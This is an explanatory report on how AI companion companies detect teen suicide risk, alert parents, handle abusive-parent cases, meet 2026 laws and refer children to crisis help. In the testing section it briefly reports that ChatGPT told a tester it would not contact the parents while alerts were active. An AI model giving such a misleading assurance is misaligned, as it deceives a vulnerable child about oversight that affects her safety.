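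Parents tended to judge by single events. Many considered a whole exchange high-risk if it mentioned suicide once, and one wanted "a text right now" if her child sent a suicidal message. Some also wanted to be told about sex, drugs, bullying or disturbing characters. The experts looked for patterns over time, such as repeated references to self-harm or lasting dependence. They preferred to involve parents only in a crisis and to offer professional resources otherwise. One expert said that no young person would willingly use a platform that logged every conversation for parents.

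The experts disagreed about when to tell someone. One thought the company should report any mention of suicide, as a counsellor would. Another would suggest a hotline after a passing mention and tell the parents if a pattern developed. The study was small and counted anyone with a relevant degree as an expert, so it is more useful for understanding these two approaches than for estimating how common they are.

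Judging by single events triggers alerts for song lyrics and bad jokes. Judging by patterns avoids an alert over one bad evening, but a child with a plan for tonight may never send a second message. A sensible rule would combine the two, sending an alert after one credible statement of a plan, but after vaguer thoughts only if they persist or become more specific. The interviews included no teens, although the conversations at issue were between teens and their companions.

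### A graded procedure

A company can often avoid overriding the child by giving her several chances to involve someone herself. The procedure has five steps:

1. Ask what she means, whether she is thinking of acting now, and whether there is anyone at home she is afraid of.
2. Encourage her to tell someone, and let her choose the person.
3. Offer to help her tell that person.
4. If she refuses and the danger is serious, tell her that the company is going to contact an adult, and say whom.
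5. Tell that adult only what is needed to keep her safe.

The companion should ask the child about home at the beginning, because the answer affects every later step. If it asks only after she has refused to tell her parents, it may already have urged her to confide in the person who hurts her.

The person in the second step doesn't have to be a parent. An aunt, a school nurse or a friend's mother may be easier to tell and may well bring in the parents later. The third step helps because some teens are willing to tell someone but can't get the words out. The companion can suggest a message such as "I've been having scary thoughts and I don't want to be on my own tonight", which the teen can change and send from her own phone. She may say she has sent it when she hasn't, so if she has a plan, the company should treat her as still in danger until an adult has answered.

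At the fourth step, the companion might say, "I'm worried you could die tonight, so our safety team is going to contact your mum. Is there anything you want them to leave out?" The child can't veto the call, but she can still influence how it goes, and she won't first learn about it from her mother. The objection is that a warning gives her time to run away or harm herself sooner. When that seems likely, the company should tell her and contact the adult at the same time.

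The minimum to tell an adult in the fifth step is usually that the child may hurt herself, how soon, and what the adult should do first. Her mother doesn't need the transcript, the name of the girl she likes, or what she said about her parents' marriage.

Software can carry out the first three steps, but a trained person should decide on the fourth because many of a classifier's flags are wrong. The company also needs time limits, or a child who keeps saying "maybe tomorrow" could stay at the second step for a week. A limit of days may be reasonable for a child who has thoughts of self-harm but no plan, and a limit of minutes for one who plans to act tonight.

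### Three cases

A 14-year-old girl fails an exam and writes to her AI companion that she sometimes wishes she wouldn't wake up. The companion asks whether she is thinking about killing herself. She says no, and adds that she has never planned or tried anything and isn't afraid of anyone at home. The companion stays on the subject for a while, asks who she could talk to, and tells her how to reach a crisis line, but it doesn't alert anyone.

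Her mother might well want to know, as would many of the parents in the study by Yu and colleagues. But the girl is at the mild end of the scale, and an alert would teach her that her parents will be told even when she admits this little. If she writes the same thing on four nights in two weeks, or starts to mention how or when, a reviewer should look again. This approach will occasionally be wrong, because some children deny a plan they have.

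A 16-year-old boy writes that he is going to kill himself tonight. He is alone, his mother is at work, and he doesn't want her to know. He has said nothing to suggest that she would hurt him. In this case the steps take minutes. The companion asks whether he is in immediate danger, gives him a crisis line and the emergency number, and urges him to call his mother or let someone else call her. Meanwhile, a reviewer reads the conversation before any others in the queue. If the reviewer agrees that the danger is real, the company tells the boy that it will contact his mother, then does so. If she doesn't answer and the company knows where he is, it tries emergency services.

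The arguments against telling his mother are weak in this case. He was told about the exception in the opening notice, the danger is close, and she can act. The most serious doubt is whether the company would respond quickly enough, so the crisis line can't be held back until the reviewer is done.

A 15-year-old girl has a plan to harm herself this weekend. When the companion asks about home, she writes that her father beats her and that he is the adult linked to her account. The ordinary alert would go to him, so the company should block it and have a person on its staff take over the decision straight away. With the girl's help, that person looks for another adult to tell, such as a grandmother or a teacher. Her mother may be an option, but only if the girl thinks her mother would keep it from her father.

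When a child says her father is violent, the company can't check whether it's true, and some teens will invent a reason to stop an alert. But dismissing a true story is much worse than believing a false one, because it sends a violent man a message about his daughter, while the other mistake only means that her grandmother hears about the plan instead of her father. "My dad would kill me" is usually a figure of speech, so when a child writes it, the companion should ask what she thinks he would actually do.

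If she names nobody and the weekend is approaching, the company still has to act. It can contact child protection services, or emergency services once the danger is immediate. Both can be distressing, and a police officer at the door may frighten a suicidal child. A California bill on suicide crises in schools, summarised by CalMatters, would have schools involve the police only when a pupil's life is in imminent danger and a mental health professional can't meet their needs. A companion company could adopt the same limit, although it has no school counsellor to send instead.

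### Children's rights and data protection

The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child supports arguments both for and against telling someone without the child's consent. It recognises the child's right to life, makes the child's best interests a primary consideration, protects children from arbitrary interference with their privacy, and gives their views weight according to their age and maturity. The committee that monitors the convention says "best interests" applies to children as a group as well as to each child. On that reading, the decision should take into account both the danger to the girl and other children's willingness to confide. In 2021 the committee also warned that careless safety monitoring can keep a child from contacting a helpline.

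The convention binds governments rather than companies, and the United States has not ratified it. It affects companies that make AI companions mostly through national laws, such as data protection laws.

Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal ground to send an alert, because doing so uses personal data. One ground is that the use is necessary to protect someone's vital interests, which essentially means their life. For health data, such as a disclosure of suicidal thoughts, the person must also be physically or legally incapable of consenting. An unconscious child qualifies. A 15-year-old who types "please don't tell them" is physically capable of refusing, so the company would have to argue that she is legally incapable of consenting. Whether she is may depend on her country and age.

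National law can provide a clearer legal basis. Britain's Data Protection Act 2018 lets organisations use sensitive data without consent in some circumstances when this is necessary to protect a child from harm. A company should settle its legal basis before launch. Asking for consent to alerts during setup is a poor solution if the company will send them even after the child withdraws that consent. These legal grounds permit an alert but don't require one.

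### Why therapists' duties rarely reach companions

Therapists' best-known duty to break a confidence concerns danger to other people. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient threatens someone must take reasonable steps to protect the intended victim. Two years later, in *Bellah v. Greenson*, a California appeal court declined to extend that duty to warning parents that their daughter might kill herself. Therapists must still treat a suicidal patient with reasonable care, and for a child that often means telling a parent.

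Schools can have a more direct duty. Nicole Eisel, a 13-year-old from Maryland, told friends that she intended to kill herself. Two school counsellors heard about it and asked her. When she denied it, they didn't pursue it further or tell her father, and she died soon afterwards. In 1991 Maryland's highest court held that school counsellors who know of a pupil's suicidal intent must use reasonable means to prevent the suicide, which can include warning a parent.

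American states also require certain professionals, including doctors, teachers and therapists, to report suspected child abuse. A companion company usually has none of these duties because they depend on a licence, a job or a recognised relationship with the child, and the company's terms typically deny that it provides therapy. But some states require every adult to report suspected abuse, so a reviewer who reads that a father beats his daughter may have a personal duty to report it. The lawsuits against OpenAI and others could also lead courts to recognise new duties for companies.

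### Laws of 2026 on telling parents

Most new American laws on AI companions require a referral to crisis services but don't require companies to tell a parent. According to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026), all 12 state laws it counted by mid-2026 require companies to make reasonable efforts to direct users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. The paper mentions no duty to tell a parent. That could change quickly, since the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) lists nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states.

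China's rules on human-like AI services, which took effect on 15 July 2026, go furthest in requiring disclosure. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a provider that detects an intention to self-harm or die by suicide must intervene and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. The summary describes no exception for a dangerous guardian, although a provider may be able to contact the emergency contact instead. Parents must also be able to receive safety alerts and see summaries of how their child uses the service.

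California's new law is easy to misread. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026 and it is called Adam's Law, after Adam Raine. Lecher reported that companies will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, and Senator Padilla's office also described notice to a parent as a requirement. The text published by CalMatters (2026) gives companies a choice. When a company determines that there is a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must do at least one of two things:

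- notify the parent, if the child's account is linked to a parent's, as soon as practicable;
- give the child a direct connection to the 988 crisis line or an equivalent.

A company can therefore comply without telling a parent. If it chooses to notify one, it must tell the child, and it may use this option only if notifying the parent doesn't risk serious harm to the child. The company must also clearly explain to children with linked accounts that a parent may hear about signs of danger. Most of the new duties start on 1 July 2027, according to *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026).

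The law also turns off a companion's memory of earlier conversations by default for children, but its definition of memory excludes information needed for the child's safety. A company may therefore keep track of a child's repeated suicidal thoughts, and judge by the pattern, while memory of other personal details stays off.

Notifying a parent and referring the child to a crisis line suit different children. A boy who is alone tonight needs his mother as well as a crisis line number, but the law lets a company give him only the number. For a girl whose father beats her, the crisis line is the only safe option of the two. The law doesn't specify how a company should find out whether a parent is safe to contact. Unless the child has already said, the company will have to ask.

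## Sending an alert to a parent

A company that decides to alert a parent has to reach the right adult quickly and say something useful. OpenAI has sent parent alerts since September 2025 and Meta since July 2026, and Google seems to be building its own. Schools have used similar warning software for much longer, and it usually alerts staff first.

### From linked account to message

ChatGPT can alert a parent only after the parent and teen link their accounts. Either can send the invitation, and the other has to accept it, according to OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT*. The parent can then change some settings but can't read the teen's chats. Each teen can link to only one adult at a time, so if the parents live apart, the alert may go to the parent the teen isn't staying with.

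When software detects signs of a serious self-harm concern in a teen's ChatGPT conversation, a small team of trained reviewers decides whether the teen seems to be in acute distress. If so, the parent gets an email, text or push notification. According to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025), the company expected some false alarms but preferred them to staying silent. At first, parents could expect to wait hours for an alert after the software flagged a conversation, according to MindSite News' *OpenAI launches parental safety controls for ChatGPT after a teen’s death*. OpenAI has since committed to sending alerts in less than an hour, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026).

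OpenAI extended the alerts twice in 2026. In July it began telling parents when it deactivates a linked account over violent threats or acts of violence. It says it doesn't intend these alerts to cover fiction, gaming or general anger. Engadget's *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off* reports that the company had promised stronger safety measures after failing to tell Canadian authorities that it had banned the account of the suspect in a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. On 18 August OpenAI announced alerts about eating disorders. They started on 10 September, according to Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens*. For about three weeks, then, some parents may have relied on alerts that didn't exist yet.

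ChatGPT's alerts are on by default, and a parent can opt out. A teen can unlink the accounts at any time, but OpenAI tells the parent. This notice lets a worried parent know that the alerts have stopped, but it could endanger a teen if the linked adult is violent and demands an explanation. OpenAI also ends the link when it identifies the account holder as 18 or older, so a wrong age estimate could stop alerts about a 16-year-old, although OpenAI notifies both the parent and the teen.

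Meta sends alerts to parents who use Instagram's supervision tools. Its software looks for clear references to self-harm, including subtle ones, and a person reviews every flagged chat. According to Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026), the company alerts the parent even when the teen's intent is ambiguous. OpenAI's reviewers look for acute distress, so Meta's stated threshold appears lower. Neither company has published its false alarm rate, which would show how much the two differ in practice.

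Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta will alert parents to teens’ self-harm chats with AI* that Meta's alert leaves out the teen's exact words and includes expert advice on how to raise the subject. Meta's *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask* states that supervising parents can also see up to ten topics their teen asked about in the past seven days, and that the teen sees the same list. The list includes topics that Meta AI declined to discuss, according to Meta's *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI* (2026).

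Google had not released an alert for Gemini by early November 2026, but its Android app contained text for one. In *Gemini prepares to let parents know when kids discuss self-harm*, Schenck (2026) found a banner telling the child that "safety notifications are on" and that Gemini will notify a parent if it detects chats about hurting themselves. Google may still change or drop the feature. Telling the child beforehand is honest, but the banner should add that the system can miss some of these chats.

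| | ChatGPT | Meta AI | Gemini (unreleased) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account linking | Parent or teen invites the other | Instagram supervision | Not announced |
| Self-harm trigger | Serious concern and acute distress | Clear reference, even if subtle; ambiguous cases included | Chats about hurting oneself |
| Human review | Trained team | Every flagged chat | Not announced |
| Content | Type of concern and sources of support | No exact words; expert advice | Not announced |
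| Delay | Under an hour once linking is complete | No target announced | Not announced |
| Who can stop alerts | Parent can opt out; either can unlink | Ends if supervision ends | Not announced |

### Families who never get an alert

These systems don't protect teens whose parents haven't set them up. Common Sense Media argues in *What We Still Need to Know About the New ChatGPT for Teens* that parental controls don't help most families because people don't understand or adopt them. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that fewer than 10% of teens on Instagram had supervision switched on at the end of 2022. Consumer Reports points out that even teens with linked accounts can open a second account or use ChatGPT without logging in.

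Low uptake of linked accounts can prevent more correct alerts than poor detection does. In the earlier example of one million teens, 1,500 were in danger and reviewers correctly confirmed 1,215 of them. If only 10% of teens have linked accounts, and those in danger are as likely to have them as anyone else, about 122 families would get a correct alert. Perfect detection would raise that to 150. Doubling the share of teens with linked accounts instead would raise it to 243.

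A teen who gave an adult's age may also miss the protections. Common Sense Media's testers sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days from accounts registered to 19-year-olds, and ChatGPT never moved the accounts to the teen version, even when the testers said they were 13. *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that its age prediction can take up to two weeks. The test may have ended too soon to show that age prediction fails, but a child in crisis could go up to two weeks without the protections.

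### More than a dozen accounts and no alerts

Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute tested ChatGPT with more than 4,000 prompts between July and September 2026, about half of them after the launch of ChatGPT for Teens. To test the alerts, it created more than a dozen free accounts with no chat history and linked each one to a parent's account. Testers played four invented teens and wrote explicitly about suicide, self-injury or disordered eating. None of the conversations, which lasted from less than five minutes to an hour, produced an alert.

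The testers did receive four alerts during weeks of broader testing on two other linked accounts, both registered to 13-year-olds.

| | Before the launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 990 | 450 |
| Prompts that psychiatrists thought needed a crisis resource | 541 | 251 |
| Alerts | 2 | 2 |
| Arrival | 3 hours and 3 days after the first crisis-level disclosure | Within an hour of testing on the topic |

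The figure of two alerts in 450 prompts makes the system look worse than it was, because a parent doesn't need an alert for every message and the 251 prompts covered conditions such as psychosis and depression as well as self-harm. The three-day delay is more worrying. So is the fact that neither later alert gave the time of the conversation or led to another alert as the teen kept writing about the same subjects.

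Sending no alert may have been right in some conversations. One invented teen had an abusive father, and one message warned that the user's father would kill them if ChatGPT contacted him. A better test would also count alerts sent to a dangerous adult as failures and check whether the company looked for someone else to contact.

ChatGPT also told one tester that it wouldn't contact the parents, although the account was linked and alerts were on. This may have been literally true, since OpenAI's staff, not the chatbot, decide whether to send an alert. But a 16-year-old would still take it as a promise that their parents won't find out.

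For comparison, Common Sense Media reports that mental health apps designed for teens phoned a parent or guardian within 15 minutes of a user first disclosing similar material. Those apps serve far fewer people, and their users expect them to deal with mental health. But they show that a fast phone call is possible.

### The dispute over linking

OpenAI objected that much of the alert testing took place before the accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours. A company representative told Tech Times UK that OpenAI has to confirm a parent's identity to avoid connecting a teen to "the wrong parent" or someone dangerous. This is a good reason for a delay, because an alert sent to the wrong adult would reveal a child's crisis to a stranger.

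The company told the testers about the wait when it reviewed a draft of their findings, and later added to its help pages that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work. The testers then found that some of their accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. Tom Siegel, the institute's head, said that several of the accounts linked for longer had still produced no alerts, according to NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026). Fowler (2026), a member of the institute, also describes failures "well beyond that window" in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*.

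OpenAI's objection therefore explains only some of the missing alerts. The others show that a parent can't rely on the feature, but the testers didn't publish how many accounts had passed the three-hour mark, so nobody can calculate a failure rate.

The testers also concluded, on weaker evidence, that alerts depend on a history of sensitive conversations rather than on how serious a message is. The accounts that produced alerts had weeks of such history, but they had also been linked for longer and had sent many more prompts. The alerts after the launch came from a paid account, while the new test accounts were free. Any of these differences might have affected whether an alert was sent.

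A better experiment would link all the accounts a week in advance, use half for homework and half for sensitive subjects during that week, and then send the same disclosure from every account. If only the accounts used for sensitive subjects triggered alerts, their earlier conversations would be the likely cause. A parent might then get no alert when a girl who has used ChatGPT only for algebra mentions suicide for the first time.

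According to Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, the institute gets part of its funding from companies whose products it evaluates, but says it keeps full editorial control. Common Sense Media had also advised OpenAI on the original parental controls.

Whatever the cause of the missing alerts, a parent who links accounts because she is worried about her child may not receive any until the next day. The app should tell both of them that alerts aren't active yet, and confirm when they are. Companies could also send a test alert during setup to catch a wrong phone number or a spam filter before a real alert is missed.

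### An earlier test in Texas

In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of OpenAI's Parental Control System* (2026), Ersoz, Afroogh and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin found that ChatGPT's alerts were inconsistent. They tested seven kinds of risk using a child's account linked to a parent's inbox. Conversations about physical harm produced the most alerts, but only intermittently. Pornography and some health questions occasionally produced alerts, and privacy violations, fraud, hate speech and malware produced none.

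OpenAI designed its original alerts for self-harm, so the lack of alerts in those four categories doesn't mean the system was broken. Ersoz and colleagues suggest extending alerts to those categories or letting families choose. Some parents would welcome that, particularly if someone were defrauding their child. But a parent who gets frequent messages about swearing and computer viruses may not open the one about suicide. A weekly summary would suit less urgent subjects better.

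The inconsistent alerts about physical harm are a more serious problem, and they fit what Common Sense Media found later. Neither study can show whether the software failed to flag the conversation, a reviewer dismissed it, or the email didn't arrive. The Texas researchers also used messages written by a language model, which may not sound like a real child's.

### What schools have learned from monitoring pupils

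Gaggle scans the documents, emails and chats in pupils' school accounts, and its staff review what the software flags before contacting the school. In 2025 the Associated Press and The Seattle Times reported that about 1,500 American school districts used it to monitor around six million pupils. GoGuardian Beacon checks pupils' online searches and writing on school accounts or devices for signs of suicide and self-harm. Both can contact designated staff outside school hours, and some schools involve the police when nobody else is available.

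Many of these alerts turn out not to be serious. The Associated Press found that Gaggle flagged more than 1,200 incidents in Lawrence, Kansas, over ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including more than 200 from homework. The incidents covered nudity and violence as well as self-harm, so this isn't a false alarm rate for suicide. But human review before an alert evidently doesn't remove most false alarms, perhaps because the company's reviewers don't know, for example, that a whole class is writing about *Romeo and Juliet*.

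Alerts also arrive when schools are closed. The news site The 74 examined nearly 1,300 Gaggle reports from a six-month period in Minneapolis during the pandemic, and only a quarter reached officials between 8 a.m. and 4 p.m. on school days. Companies that make AI companions should expect a similar pattern, because children write to companions at night.

The best evidence of benefit comes from individual cases. In 2024 The New York Times reported that police in Neosho, Missouri, woke a mother at night after Beacon flagged a message from her teenage daughter. The girl had already tried to end her life, but she got to hospital in time and survived. Police in the same town also woke a 17-year-old over a poem she had written years earlier.

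Gaggle has said it saved more than 1,400 lives in the 2020–21 school year, when it monitored about five million pupils. But at the national suicide rate for Americans aged 10 to 19, fewer than 400 of those pupils would die by suicide in a year. The company's figure probably counts urgent interventions, most of which involved children who would have survived anyway, though many of them may still have needed help.

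Lynsay Ayer and colleagues at the research organisation RAND interviewed school staff and others for a 2023 report on such software. Staff said it had helped them find pupils in danger whom they would otherwise have missed. The researchers found little evidence on how accurate the software is or whether it prevents suicides. Nobody has run a study in which some districts adopt it a year before others and researchers compare what happens to their pupils.

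Some of the harm from alerts has been documented. Police in Polk County, Florida, said at school board meetings that nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years had led to 72 involuntary psychiatric examinations, or about one for every seven alerts. Some of those children may have needed an examination, but many children who are taken away for one remember it as frightening. In Tennessee, police arrested a 13-year-old girl after monitoring software flagged her joke about violence, and she spent the night in a cell.

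Monitoring can also reveal a pupil's sexuality or gender identity. Reporters who examined Gaggle records from Vancouver, Washington, found that alerts had potentially outed at least six pupils to school officials. In a 2022 survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, 29% of LGBTQ+ students said that monitoring had outed them or someone they knew. That figure overstates how often students are outed, because many respondents may have been thinking of the same classmate.

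School staff can speak to a pupil before deciding whether to call home, but a companion's message goes straight to a parent, who may know nothing about the child's state of mind and has no counsellor nearby. The message therefore has to be worded to give the parent some of the help that a good counsellor would give on the phone.

### A bad alert and a good one

Suppose a 15-year-old, Daniel, writes to a companion at 9:10 p.m. that he is going to kill himself tonight. His boyfriend has left him, and his parents don't know he is gay. He isn't afraid of his mother, who is downstairs, and a reviewer believes he is in danger. An alert could easily make things worse:

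> URGENT: Concerning activity on Daniel's account! He wrote: "Since Marcus dumped me I don't want to be here." Our AI puts his suicide risk at 87%. Log in now to learn more.

This alert outs Daniel to his mother and gives her a probability that no system can justify. It omits when he wrote the message and what she should do. Requiring her to log in makes the alert look like a scam and wastes time, perhaps ten minutes if she has to reset her password.

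A better alert would tell her what to do first:

> Daniel may be in danger. Please go to him now and stay with him. At 9:10 p.m. he told our AI companion that he is thinking about killing himself tonight. A trained member of our staff read the conversation and is worried. We could be wrong, so ask him calmly and directly if he is thinking about suicide, and listen. If he is hurt or you can't find him, call 911. If you need advice, call or text 988. Daniel knows we are contacting you. Reply YES when you are with him, or call us on this number.

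This gives his mother the danger and the time, but not the reason for his despair, which Daniel can tell her himself if he wants to. The actual ChatGPT self-harm alert that Common Sense Media received said OpenAI had "recently detected a prompt". A parent can't tell from "recently" whether to check on the child immediately or wait until morning.

Without a reply, the company can't tell whether anyone has seen the message. If Daniel's mother doesn't answer within a few minutes, a person should phone her. The company should also keep the details out of the notification preview, since a younger brother might see them on her phone.

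The alert's wording should match the level of danger. If Daniel had written several times about wishing he were dead but had no plan, telling his mother to "go to him now" would cause needless panic. The alert could instead ask her to find a quiet moment that day, tell her what to ask him, and suggest arranging a professional assessment.

### After the alert arrives

The parent should go to the child, or send a trusted adult who is closer. "I got a message that worried me, and I'm glad you're here" is a better opening than "What have you been telling that thing?" The parent can then ask directly about suicide. If the child says yes, the parent shouldn't leave them alone, and should put anything the child could use to hurt themselves out of reach. A crisis line can advise the parent as well as the child.

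Some children will deny what the alert reported or say they were joking. They may have been, but a parent shouldn't drop the subject after one embarrassed "no", especially if the alert described a plan. The parent also shouldn't demand to read the whole chat. The immediate aim is to find out whether the child is safe and make it easier for them to talk again.

A doctor or mental health professional should assess a child who has been thinking about suicide, on the same day if the child has a plan. If the alert was a false alarm, the parent should tell the company and should not punish the child for it. An apology from the company to both of them would also be appropriate.

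### When a company calls emergency services

A company should call emergency services when a child has already been badly hurt, or when a child is about to act and no safe adult can reach them in time. It shouldn't routinely call emergency services just because a parent hasn't opened an email. In 2025 OpenAI said it was still working out when to contact police or other emergency services, and gave the example of an imminent threat to life when it can't reach a parent. Meta is building a way to call emergency services about adults' and teens' chats with Meta AI.

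Meta already refers some Facebook and Instagram posts to emergency services. It made more than 19,000 of these referrals worldwide in 2025, or about 52 a day. The company didn't say how many of the people referred were in danger, how long responders took or whether anyone came to harm during a visit. The total shows that a company can make referrals on a large scale, but it doesn't show whether they help people.

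The first difficulty is finding the child. A company may have only an email address and an IP address, which often identifies a town or a network rather than a house. In the United States, a 911 call normally goes to a centre near the caller, so a reviewer in California would have to find the right centre for a child in Ohio. Asking the child where they are may be the fastest way to get an address, but a child who doesn't want help may refuse to answer or close the app.

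The police visit can also go badly. In 2018 The New York Times reported that a police officer had taken an Ohio woman to hospital after a warning from Facebook, although she said she wasn't suicidal. The officer couldn't be sure she was telling the truth, but she had little chance to refuse. The Washington Post counted 178 cases between 2019 and 2021 in which American police shot and killed someone they had been called to help. These shootings are a tiny share of all such calls, but they are a good reason to ask for an ambulance or a mobile mental health team where one can come quickly enough.

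Someone could also log in as another child and type a suicide threat to send police to that child's home. Reviewers should look for signs that someone else is using the account, but they can't wait for certainty when a life may be at risk. They should tell the dispatcher what they know and what they don't. "A 16-year-old wrote this eight minutes ago, and we have not confirmed the address" is more useful than "suicidal male at this location", and less likely to lead officers to expect violence.

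The American 988 crisis line reports that fewer than 2% of its calls require emergency services, which suggests that many conversations about suicide don't need them. A companion company might need emergency services for a larger share of its confirmed cases, because 988 callers have chosen to speak to a counsellor. But if the company used them in most cases, it would probably be contacting people too late or sending police when a phone call would be enough.

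### Figures a company should publish

OpenAI released its first report on teen use in October 2026, according to Chakarian (2026), in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*. Regular reports of that kind would be a sensible place for figures on alerts. Common Sense Media found that OpenAI had published no safety data for individual features that would let parents or outside evaluators check what it promised at launch. Companies should publish at least four figures:

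| Figure | How to measure it | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts sent | Number per 100,000 linked accounts, by reason | A low number may mean poor detection |
| Time to delivery | From the child's message to the alert's arrival | Starting the clock at human review hides the queue |
| Share confirmed | Follow-up with families and, where possible, clinicians | A child's denial may look like a false alarm |
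| Harm reported | Violence, punishment, outing, wrong recipients and harm during police visits | A violent parent won't report it |

The company should publish the slowest alert times as well as the median. If nine alerts arrive in 20 minutes and a tenth takes three days, the median is still 20 minutes. The company should also report daytime and nighttime alerts separately and show how many teens have linked accounts, since only families with linked accounts can receive alerts.

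The company has to ask children as well as their parents whether an alert led to harm. It could offer children a private way to report what happened, run by an outside organisation so that a frightened child doesn't have to complain to the company that sent the alert. Families who reply won't be typical, so the company should also say how many it contacted and how many answered.

None of the four figures includes children the system missed. To estimate how many it misses, a company could let independent testers use accounts that its reviewers can't recognise as tests. Clinicians would decide beforehand which conversations should lead to an alert. In some of these, the linked parent would be dangerous and the company should alert someone else. The company would then publish how often it alerted the right adult, alerted the wrong one or did nothing.

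## Referring a child to human help

A referral directs a child to a person or service that can help, such as a crisis line, an aunt or a school counsellor. Unlike an alert, which reaches an adult whatever the child does next, a referral works only if the child acts on it. Companies will refer children far more often than they alert anyone, since most children who mention suicide aren't in immediate danger and many have no linked parent. But in Common Sense Media's tests, ChatGPT missed over a quarter of the referrals it should have made.

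### From the first reply to the next day

A companion can follow roughly the same order as a good helpline counsellor. It acknowledges what the child said, asks directly about suicide, checks whether she is safe now, helps her think of an adult she trusts, connects her to human help, and later asks how it went. If she is about to harm herself, it connects her first.

Acknowledging what the child said takes a sentence or two, such as "Thank you for telling me. That sounds frightening." In a 2007 study, Brian Mishara and colleagues listened in on more than 1,400 crisis calls to 14 American helplines. Calls went better when the helper showed empathy and respect and worked through the problem with the caller. Active listening, such as reflecting the caller's words back, made no clear difference on its own. Language models are very good at this kind of reflecting, so a companion could easily sound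 caring without offering what helped these callers.

The best evidence that it is safe to ask about suicide is still the 2005 school trial by Gould and colleagues, which found no increase in distress or suicidal thinking. The researchers randomly assigned whole classrooms at six suburban New York high schools to a survey with or without questions about suicidal thoughts and behaviour, according to *When Self-Reliance Is Not Safe*, a later paper on the same students. *Adolescents’ reactions to participating in ethically sensitive research* found that high-risk students, such as those with depressive symptoms or a past attempt, reported less distress if their survey included the questions.

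These students knew they were taking part in a screening programme, and their parents could keep them out of it. *The effects of interventions preventing self-harm and suicide in children and adolescents*, an overview of reviews, covers two other studies with 2,650 adolescents in which screening caused no serious harm, but rates the certainty of that evidence as very low. None of this research involved a companion. Still, all of it suggests that asking about self-harm does not cause serious harm, and a companion that avoids asking may leave a child to deal with those thoughts alone.

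The companion needs to check whether the child is already hurt, whether she might act tonight and whether anyone is with her. A child who is hurt needs an ambulance. If a child has suicidal thoughts but doesn't expect to act on them, there is time to prepare for the next crisis. Clinicians do this with a safety plan, a method that Barbara Stanley and Gregory Brown developed. The patient writes a short list of warning signs, things that take their mind off the thoughts, people to be with, people to ask for help, professional contacts and ways to make their surroundings safer.

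Stanley, Brown and colleagues (2018) studied patients in emergency departments at American veterans' hospitals. Over six months, 3% of the 1,186 patients who made a safety plan and received follow-up calls showed suicidal behaviour, compared with 5.3% of the 454 who had usual care. The patients were not randomly assigned, and most were adult men. *Understanding suicidal transitions in Australian adults* also describes online safety planning as reducing suicidal behaviour. Studies with children are fewer and mostly small.

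A companion could reasonably help a teen write down steps such as "sit in the kitchen with Gran" and "text Auntie Jo", but it should be careful about going much further. From July 2027, California will require companies to take reasonable measures to stop companions from attempting to treat a child's mental health, unless the product is a regulated medical device. A full safety plan might count as treatment under that rule.

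When the companion asks about a trusted adult, "Who do you feel OK around?" is a better question than "Can you tell your parents?" because it lets the child name a football coach or an older cousin. The question is worth asking even if the child says she can cope alone. In the same New York schools, at-risk students who tried to solve every problem by themselves had more suicidal thoughts and depressive symptoms two years later, even after accounting for how they felt at the start. Self-reliance may not have caused this, but it isn't good evidence that a child is fine.

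Following up can be as simple as asking the next day whether she spoke to her aunt. In another study by Gould and colleagues, crisis centres called people back after their first call, and about 80% of the 550 people interviewed said the follow-up had helped stop them from killing themselves. People who accept a second call probably value it more than those who refuse, so the figure may overstate the benefit.

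New laws make following up harder. Adam's Law will turn off push notifications for children unless a parent turns them on, so a follow-up question may have to wait until the child next opens the app. New York's ban on bringing up older disclosures could forbid the question if read literally. Both states should add an exception for safety.

### Four ways to connect a child

Companies can make a referral in several forms, which differ mainly in how much they leave to the child.

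| Form | Example | What the child still has to do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed number | "If you need help, call or text 988" | Decide, dial, wait, explain | Easy to ignore |
| Tailored suggestion | "You said you hate phone calls. You can text them instead." | Decide, dial, wait, explain | The companion has to learn her reason |
| One-tap connection | A button that opens a call or text to the crisis line | Decide, wait, explain | Nobody may answer quickly |
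| Warm handover | A counsellor joins the chat, and the companion stays until they have made contact | Agree, then talk | Needs staff day and night |

Some children drop out at each extra task. If 70% (an invented figure) completed each of the four tasks in the first row, only 24% would get as far as talking to someone. A button that dials for them would remove one task and raise this to 34%. Because the losses multiply, small obstacles matter a lot to a child who is exhausted and ambivalent.

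Adam Jaroszewski, Robert Morris and Matthew Nock tested tailored suggestions in a randomised trial, published in 2019, on Koko, an app where people support one another. When software detected signs of a crisis in someone's post, the app offered crisis services. Some people also got a short automated exchange that asked what might stop them from using those services and responded to their reason. Only 21.8% of participants said they were very likely to use the referral. The most common reasons for hesitating were that they just wanted to chat and that their thoughts were too intense.

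A few hours later, the group that got the extra exchange reported a 23% increase in the use of crisis services. This result is encouraging but uncertain, because only 41.3% of participants answered the follow-up and nobody checked their answers with the services. The trial wasn't specifically about children, but its participants resembled companion users in one important way, since they had typed something alarming into an app without asking for a helpline.

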